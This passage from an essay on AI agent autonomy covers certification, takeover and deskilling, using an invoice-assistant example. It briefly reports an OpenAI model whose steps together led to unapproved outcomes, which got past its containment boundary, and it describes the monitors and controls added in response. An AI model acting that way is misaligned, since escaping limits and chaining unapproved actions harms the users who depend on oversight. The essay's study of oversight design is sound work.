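- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The monitor addresses a weakness of approving actions one by one. In one incident, each step could have looked acceptable on its own, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. A similar check on an invoice assistant would review together the week's changes to a supplier's record, the splitting of a bill and the payments that followed.

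OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards. The first version of the monitor interrupted people more than necessary, and the company has been adjusting it since.

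This is OpenAI's own account, with no error rates and no outside check of the severity ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the model may not repeat an unwanted action during a replay, and the replay may look clean only by chance. Replaying known failures also can't reveal new kinds of failure, and the original problem was a new kind. The order of OpenAI's steps is still a good model for a smaller organisation. It stopped the work first, changed both the model and the controls around it, and then restored only partial access. If it had only retrained the model, it would have been relying on controls that had already failed to catch the next unexpected behaviour.

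The account comes from a research company whose staff could pause the model at any time and study the logs. A builders' merchant would depend on its vendor for most of that, but the owner herself can return the assistant to only making proposals, without knowing what went wrong inside the model.

### Certifying how much help an agent needs

Few customers can run trials on this scale, so it would help if an outside body tested agents for them. It could use assisted evaluation, the test in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that rates an agent by how much help it needs. A person or another AI model helps the agent when needed and logs the help given.

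Suppose a tester requires the invoice assistant to have a 99% success rate. Working alone, it gets 97% of the test invoices right. With a person who can only approve or reject payments, it reaches 98%. When it can also ask for advice, such as which of two orders a bill belongs to, it reaches 99.4%. The tester would therefore rate it at the level where the user acts as a consultant. Testing every level can take five rounds, so the essay suggests starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

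The rounds also have to be long. By the 3/*n* rule, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 invoices without a failure, or 1,500 runs over five rounds. Using an AI model as the helper would make this easier, but the model may not behave like a clerk with other work to do. A careful human tester has the same drawback. If she catches nine errors in ten and the clerk who later uses the product catches one in ten, the agent will get a higher rating than its performance with the clerk justifies.

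The essay proposes using such results to issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. The submission would include an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. Its certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may run with a particular model, set of instructions and tools, in a particular environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

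That makes the certificate more accurate than a permanent seal of approval, but also much harder to maintain. The essay allows faster renewal for minor updates, but a version number may not show whether an update is minor. GPT-6.1 Astra is numbered like a minor update, yet its developer found it unfit for release. It might be safer to base the speed of renewal on the results of a fixed set of tests for scope and reporting, whatever the developer calls the update.

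A certificate would also be too general for some customers. It could show the merchant that the assistant has worked well for an approver on typical invoices, and save her from testing products that had failed certification. She would still have to check the assistant on her own suppliers' invoices. If it passed that check while her clerk was still approving everything, she would have found a small deployment overhang, with better evidence than a comparison of time horizons.

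### Whether autonomy should have a ceiling

Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose building fully autonomous agents, would limit autonomy no matter how well an agent performs. On this view, an agent that does well in a trial could ask people fewer questions, but it could never work entirely without them.

The statistics partly support their position. A trial reveals frequent, small errors but not rare disasters. If the owner could tolerate a ruinous mistake only once in a million payments, she would need about three million clean ones to show that the assistant was safe enough, which would take 240 years at her present rate. A vendor with 1,000 such customers could collect the same number in 60 working days, but only if they all used the same model, had similar bills and reported their errors. Even then, the vendor's record would be little evidence of how the assistant would handle an attack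 that nobody had tried yet.

The danger an agent poses depends on what it can access as well as how autonomous it is. An unsupervised agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little harm, while an agent that can empty a bank account is dangerous even if a tired clerk approves each step. If approval catches only one error in twenty, restricting the agent's access adds much more safety than requiring approval. The essay on levels is more willing to accept full autonomy in a closed environment for the same reason.

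OpenAI's long-running model weakens one part of this reply. Its users also had a boundary that was supposed to contain it, and the model got past it. A persistent agent has more time to find a way out of a closed environment than any test allows. This supports setting limits the agent cannot change, such as the bank's own payee list, and making sure someone can still switch the agent off.

Much of the disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. At the essay's observer level, an agent neither requires a user's involvement nor allows it, apart from the off-switch, but these are separate properties. An assistant that pays electricity bills without asking the clerk can still let her hold a payment, lower the limit or take over a supplier's payments. Banning all agents that don't require a user's involvement would rule out a great deal of useful and fairly safe work. If the ban covered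 only agents that nobody can correct, the merchant would lose almost nothing, because the assistant saves the clerk's time by working without her, and preventing her from stepping in wouldn't save any more.

The second kind of ceiling seems right for most business products. The hardest cases are those where people can intervene but usually do so badly. Even then, a developer could restrict who may intervene, or require a second person to approve their changes, before removing the controls altogether.

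## Keeping people able to supervise and take over

People sometimes intervene badly because they are out of practice, and lowering an assistant's autonomy works only if someone can still do its job. The builders' merchant can return its assistant to making proposals at any time, but the clerk then has to pay 50 bills a day, and she may not have paid one by hand for two years.

### Bainbridge's ironies

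*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants where a computer handled normal running and an operator could take over. Designers automated the tasks they could, and those left to the operator were often the hardest, because something was usually already wrong with the plant when she took over. She then needed more skill than usual, but automation had removed the routine work that used to keep her in practice.

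Physical skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator may overshoot when adjusting the plant, and then be unable to tell whether its odd response comes from the fault or from her own correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

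The same can happen with invoices. As the assistant pays more bills alone, the clerk handles fewer and gets worse at spotting wrong ones. She then catches fewer of the assistant's errors, so its record looks cleaner and the owner may give it still more freedom.

Experienced clerks also retire during a transition that lasts years. Suppose a newcomer has to work through 3,000 invoices to learn what normal ones look like. The bookkeeper's office receives 500 a month, so this takes six months if the newcomer handles all of them, but 25 years if the assistant refers only 2% to a person.

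### Skill that experts lose

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

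The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study was observational, and other things changed during it. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that something besides lost skill lowered detection.

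In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Other studies of colonoscopy found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. That lasting gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some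 of whom did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall to roughly 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies by Okumura and others. Doctors' detection without the AI didn't decline, and those who were already good at it improved. However, the study covered one centre, its authors included developers of the AI, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

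Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, and the effect may fade once they stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring for the bookkeeper, who has to supervise her assistant while using it.

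### Skill that newcomers never acquire

Researchers can test learning more directly by randomly assigning who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers use an unfamiliar code library, half of them with a chat assistant that could write the code. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks.

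The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a supervisor most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may just have been more curious. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because people using agents spend less time thinking about what to ask, but they didn't test an agent.

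The 55 students in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) wrote better code with AI, scoring 89% against 69% without it, but remembered less of it. Right after the session, 41% of those with AI couldn't recall a single line, compared with 4% of those without. The gap in overall recall was the same 48 hours later. On one task, the students without AI worked nearly twice as long, which may explain some of the difference. Remembering code is also a different skill from correcting it.

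AI improved learning in a larger experiment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which of them could use AI. Those who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. A small group mainly had it write the essay, and their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students who had not been allowed AI.

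The instructions may explain much of the conflict. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly by results. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to how most offices work. Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and others in which using a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

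### What expertise adds when people direct an agent

These losses would matter less if agents worked equally well for everyone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task and judged how the session ended. To count as a "verified success", a session needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, as well as Claude's judgment that it had succeeded. A session "hit trouble" if it showed clear evidence of failure along the way, such as errors or a frustrated user.

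| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, not of programming. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case the script gets wrong at month-end. Most of the benefit came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a clerk may need only a working knowledge of the accounts to direct an assistant well, though catching a careful forgery may take more.

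Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, but it didn't assign expertise at random. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. The data also can't show whether using the agent increased or reduced anyone's expertise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap, because usage records show people applying existing skills but not whether they are acquiring new ones.

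### Taking over from a car and from an office agent

Taking over can be hard even for people who still have the skill, as research on driving shows. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must be ready to take over when the car alerts her.

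In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Driving well again takes longer. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off.

Office software such as an invoice assistant has one advantage over a car at speed, because it can usually stop and wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and holding a payment until the next day is usually both.

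In other respects the clerk is worse off than the drivers in the simulators. A driver who looks up can see most of what she needs through the windscreen, but a clerk may have to read a month of emails to learn why a bill is in dispute. Bainbridge's plant operators had a similar problem, and might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took over. The clerk may also have lost the skill to do the work herself, whereas the drivers still knew how to drive. And the drivers got a signal when they had to take over, but no alarm goes off when an invoice is forged.

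### Designs that preserve skill

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

She offered these as untested proposals, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough. After AI was introduced there, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without it, so if they did get worse, regular unaided work didn't prevent it.

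Practice may still be cheap enough to try. If the bookkeeper enters 25 bills a month by hand at three minutes each, the practice costs $75 a month at $60 an hour. Suppose five suppliers change their bank details each month, 10% of the resulting payments are wrong, and each error costs $5,000. The practice would pay for itself if it helped her catch another 3% of those errors. Most bills are easy, so the practice should include some old forgeries and disputed bills.

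Clerks at the hospital could take turns processing a sample of bills without seeing the assistant's proposals. This would keep them in practice and, as at the start of the merchant's trial, help measure the assistant's error rate. None of the studies described here tests rotation.

Tests of AI that teaches have had disappointing results so far. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment by Bassner and others in which students solved a programming task with an AI tutor that gives advice but not the solution, with a general chatbot, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned measurably more.

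Another option is to make help slightly harder to get. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used AI more often when it was easier to get, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked for more help, which could explain some of the difference. An invoice assistant could ask a trainee what looks wrong with a bill before showing its own assessment, but a clerk with a deadline would probably skip the question.

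The clerk can use a handover summary to see what the assistant has paid and what is still open, but reading it can't restore her skill. None of these studies tests whether summaries make takeovers safer. The tidy checklist left people more confident when they missed an error, which suggests that a summary should make it easy to check the bank's own records.

An organisation also has to test its staff without AI, because their assisted work won't reveal a decline in their skills. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao points out that someone who uses AI to replace practice can produce the same work as someone who uses it to support practice. The data are observational, but they fit the idea that supervised contests that ban AI can reveal the difference.

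The hospital could give its clerks a short test without the assistant twice a year. If it plants forgeries among the assistant's real payments instead, it should tell the clerks afterwards which ones it planted. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

### Skills that can safely go

Some skills aren't worth this effort. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software let professionals spend less time on calculation and more on finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies, and bookkeepers now have little reason to practise long addition. They also expect remembering a programming language's exact syntax to matter less as people use AI to write code.

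A person can safely lose a skill if she doesn't need it to supervise the agent and something else can do the work when the agent fails. Addition meets both conditions, because a spreadsheet can check the agent's sums or do them in its place. Recognising that a supplier's request is out of character doesn't meet the first condition, because the clerk supervising the agent is there to notice such requests.

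Entering payments by hand is a harder case because clerks don't need this skill to judge invoices, but someone will need it if the vendor withdraws the model or the hospital suspends the assistant. At three minutes each, a week of the hospital's payments would take about 92 hours to enter, so the department should keep at least three clerks who can start immediately. The others could lose the skill and relearn it from these clerks if necessary.
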